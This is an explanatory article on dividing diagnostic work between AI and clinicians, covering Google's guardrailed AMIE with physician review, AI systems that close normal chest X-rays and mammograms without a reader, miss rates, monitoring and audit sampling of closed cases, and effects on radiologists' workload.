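Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a language-model system that questions patients by text message and works out a diagnosis. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version called guardrailed AMIE. It may not tell patients a diagnosis or recommend anything tailored to them. That is left to a physician:

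1. The AI asks about symptoms, medical history and medicines until it can list some possible diagnoses.
2. It asks more questions to decide between them, then summarises the history and invites the patient to correct it.
3. Throughout, a second program checks each message for individual medical advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites the message if it finds any.
4. The AI writes a note containing the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
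5. Later, a primary care physician opens the "clinician cockpit", which displays the transcript, note and draft message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The experiment used 60 invented cases. Half involved conditions that UK guidance expects physician associates to handle independently, and half did not. Actors played the patient in each case three times, once with the AI, once with an early-career primary care physician and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the results without knowing who had done the interview, and 19 others rated the quality of the work.

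| | AI | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

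The AI also covered more of the "red flag" symptoms listed for each case (64%, compared with 40% and 52% in the human groups). But the comparison probably favors the AI, because the human interviewers had no training in text consultations or in holding back advice, which physicians normally give as they go. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of how these professions perform in practice.

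Reviewing the AI's work took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. Typing is slow, so the saving over a spoken visit could be smaller. The reviewers spent slightly longer on the AI's cases than on the human interviewers', probably because the AI's notes were wordier.

### The diagnosis is still a final sign-off

Having the AI conduct the interview divides the work, but the physician still sees the AI's diagnosis and plan before forming a view. The arrangement therefore keeps the main weakness of final sign-off.

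The cockpit does improve the review. In one case, the AI's note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician who reads the transcript can catch that. The transcript helps less when the AI never asked the right question. The AI chooses many of its questions to test its own list of diagnoses, so a physician who ignores its conclusion may still be reading a history skewed towards that conclusion.

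The reviewers judged that about 40% of the sections across all three groups needed edits for clinically significant reasons. Yet according to the raters, the edits improved the AI's diagnoses in only four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Edits to the early-career physicians' diagnoses improved them in 12 cases. The AI's diagnoses were better to begin with, so there was less room for edits to improve them and more room to make them worse. The reviewers and raters may also have disagreed about what a good answer was, since nobody had trained the reviewers for the task.

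The study didn't measure how many of the AI's errors the reviewing physicians caught, though Vedadi and colleagues write that reviewers consistently corrected details the AI had made up. The study also doesn't report how often reviewers accepted a wrong diagnosis or overrode a right one. Researchers could work out both from the same cases, but the AI's leading diagnosis was wrong in only about 11 of them, so planting errors, as the Lahore team did, would give a clearer answer.

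The cockpit might work better if it first showed only the transcript, asked the physician to record a diagnosis, and then revealed the AI's diagnosis and plan. The physician would judge the case independently, though some of the time saving would be lost. Nobody has tested this version. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar and Topol are waiting for general AI systems that would prepare cases and draft reports. If radiology gets these systems, it will face the same choice, because a drafted report is also an answer that the clinician sees first.

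### A threshold for closing cases

To divide work by case, the AI gives each scan a score for how likely it is to be abnormal. If the score is below a threshold, the AI issues a normal report and no clinician reads the scan. (This goes further than selective prediction, in which the AI withholds doubtful advice but a clinician still decides every case.)

Some hospitals already use AI scores without letting the AI close cases alone. In *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts*, Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023) studied software that two English hospital trusts were using as decision support to identify normal chest X-rays requested by general practitioners.

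Designers choose the threshold by testing the AI on scans with known results. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives a 2024 Danish study's results at three thresholds.

| Abnormal X-rays wrongly closed | Normal X-rays correctly closed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24.5% |
| 1% | 47.1% |
| 2% | 52.7% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the loosest doubles the AI's misses but closes only another 5.6% of the normal X-rays. The radiologists' reports missed 12.8% of the abnormal X-rays, so the AI looks safe at any of these settings. But Dr Plesner, one of the researchers, said the AI's mistakes were potentially more serious on average, probably because radiologists take the patient's circumstances into account.

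Jia and colleagues therefore think a confidence score isn't enough. They would also consider the patient's history, how much harm a mistake would do, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and the clinicians. Their example is COBIx, an AI that classifies bowel biopsies, of which 30% to 40% are normal. They propose these rules:

- A pathologist reads the biopsy without AI if the slide is out of focus, contains the wrong tissue or comes from a patient whose history suggests a disease the AI hasn't learned, such as a complication of a transplant.
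- If the AI is confident that the biopsy is abnormal, a pathologist reads it with the AI's result, and urgent cases come first.
- If the AI is unsure, a pathologist reads it and can ask for the AI's answer.
- If the AI is confident that the biopsy is normal but the endoscopist saw something abnormal, a pathologist reads it.
- If the AI is confident that the biopsy is normal and the endoscopist saw nothing abnormal, the AI reports it alone.

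The final rule uses the endoscopist as a second reader without adding any work. Suppose the AI confidently clears 2% of diseased biopsies, and the endoscopist sees nothing abnormal in 20% of all diseased biopsies. If these errors are independent, the AI closes only the 0.4% of diseased biopsies that both miss. The benefit is smaller if both tend to miss the same subtle diseases.

### Missed disease among the closed cases

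In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (2026), Storey, Chung and colleagues ran a commercial AI on 63,083 chest X-rays at five NHS hospital sites for a year. The trial was silent, meaning the AI's results didn't affect anyone's care. The AI called 12,422 X-rays normal. Experts found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly subtle or overlapping abnormalities.

Storey and colleagues put the miss rate at 0.05%, which is the 31 misses as a share of all the X-rays. For a patient whose X-ray the AI would close, the relevant rate is 31 of 12,422, or 0.25% (about one in 400). Both rates exclude anything that the AI and the radiologist both missed, because the AI was compared with radiologists' reports.

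Whether one in 400 is acceptable depends partly on how long it would take to find that one. If each X-ray takes a radiologist a minute, reading all 400 takes less than seven hours. In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists spent about 168 hours reading "normal" mammograms for each cancer they found among them. On these figures, the case for leaving scans unread is much weaker for the chest X-rays than for the mammograms. Storey and colleagues suggest only that hospitals might give X-rays the AI labels normal a lower priority.

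A clinic in Singapore has done something similar since January 2025. Its doctors can act at once on an X-ray that the AI marks as normal, and a radiologist reports it by the next day, according to *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*. The patient doesn't have to wait, and the radiologist can catch a tumour the AI missed within a day instead of months later, but the radiologist's workload stays the same.

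The miss rate among closed cases can also be low because few patients have the disease, not because the AI is good at finding it. This rate is one minus the negative predictive value, the share of the AI's normal results that are correct. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes an AI that checked 346 emergency chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and had a negative predictive value of 99.7%. Only four patients had a collapsed lung, and the AI missed one of them. Software that called every X-ray normal would have had a negative predictive value of 98.8%.

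The share of cases an AI can close varies just as much. Oxipit, which sells the autonomous reporting software ChestLink, says the software closes about 80% of the chest X-rays from one clinic's occupational health checks. When researchers tested ChestLink on X-rays from hospitals in the Copenhagen region, it could have closed only 7.8%, according to AuntMinnie.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

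Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective Spanish study of 31,301 women that compared ordinary double reading of mammograms with a workflow in which AI closes some cases alone. The AI (Transpara, also used in Sweden's MASAI trial) reported the low-risk mammograms as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

| | Double reading | AI closes low-risk cases |
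|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Radiologists' workload | – | 63.6% lower |

The AI can't find a cancer by closing a mammogram, so the extra cancers must have come from the mammograms that radiologists read. The radiologists had AI support for those, which makes it hard to tell what effect the autonomy itself had. The higher recall rate also means about seven more women recalled per 1,000 for each extra cancer. Allegretto gives no figure for cancers among the closed mammograms, which is the number a screening programme would most need.

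*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* calculates what would have happened if an AI alone had closed the lowest-scoring of 99,489 past Norwegian mammography examinations. Closing those with scores of 1 to 5 out of 10 would have removed 55.4% of the reading and missed 15 of the 688 cancers found at screening. Closing scores of 6 and 7 as well would have removed 70.8% and missed 21. That is about one missed cancer per 3,700 unread examinations for scores of 1 to 5, and one per 2,550 for scores of 6 and 7.

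In September 2026, the German company Vara received a CE mark, the approval a medical device needs for sale in the EU, for AI that closes clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads all the rest. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM, the main study cited in support, only modelled leaving mammograms unread and didn't test it in practice. Screening programmes also have to follow national guidelines, and Vara doesn't expect them to adopt the system immediately.

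(Autonomy is not new to medicine as a whole. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage with no clinician interpreting them, in 2018.)

### Checking the AI's closed cases

Vara uses a monitoring system called ATMON to guard against changes in equipment or in the women screened. It tracks each site's X-ray equipment, daily performance signals, cancer detection rate and recall rate. If these move outside set limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read everything.

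Such a system should be good at detecting sudden changes in the AI's scores. The newer X-ray machines in London, which seem to have raised another AI's scores, would probably have triggered an alarm within days. A rise in missed cancers is harder to detect. At the rate in PRAIM's AI group, a site that screens 10,000 women a year finds about 67 cancers. If the AI started missing five more a year, the total would drop to 62, but chance alone commonly moves it by eight in either direction.

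Radiologists can also re-read a random sample of the closed cases, though the sample has to be large. Suppose a hospital closes 10,000 chest X-rays a year with the miss rate from the Storey trial, and radiologists re-read 500 of them. They should find one or two significant misses, but they have a 29% chance of finding none. If the miss rate doubled, they would still have an 8% chance of finding none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would have to re-read about 3,000 closed cases and find no misses.

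These auditors face the same problem as the radiologists in the Evans experiment, who missed more cancers when cancers were rare. A hospital could mix known abnormal scans into the sample, which would keep the auditors alert and show how many they miss. It could also focus the audit on cases just below the threshold and check whether patients with closed cases are later found to be ill. Jia and colleagues call for this kind of follow-up, including checks that the AI doesn't systematically disadvantage any group of patients.

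The choice of auditor also affects liability. Jia and colleagues worry about clinicians becoming "liability sinks", blamed for an AI's mistake although they had no good way to evaluate its answer. If the AI closes cases without a clinician, the radiologist on duty no longer faces that risk, but clinicians who audit the cases for the manufacturer could. How hospitals, manufacturers and clinicians should share liability is still unsettled. Rajpurkar told RSNA that independent bodies might certify such systems, with clinical and technical experts involved.

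### The clinician's remaining caseload

When the AI closes a fifth of the cases, the clinician's work falls by less than a fifth, because the closed cases are usually the quickest. Suppose a radiologist has 1,000 X-rays to read. The AI closes 200 that would have taken 30 seconds each, and the other 800 take 90 seconds each. The radiologist saves 100 minutes out of 1,300, or about 8%.

The remaining cases are also more often abnormal. In the Storey trial, about 47% of all the X-rays were abnormal, compared with 57% of those the AI wouldn't have closed. The relative increase is much bigger in screening. If the AI had closed the Norwegian mammograms with scores up to 7, the cancer rate among the rest would have been 23 per 1,000, compared with 7 per 1,000 overall. Seeing disease more often could make radiologists better at finding it, as in the Evans experiment.

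But Jia and colleagues warn that clinicians who rarely see normal cases may lose their sense of what normal looks like and how common it is, and then diagnose disease in healthy people. Trainees would be worst affected because they usually learn on simple cases first. They could regain some of this practice by helping to re-read the closed cases for the audit, with an experienced radiologist checking their answers.
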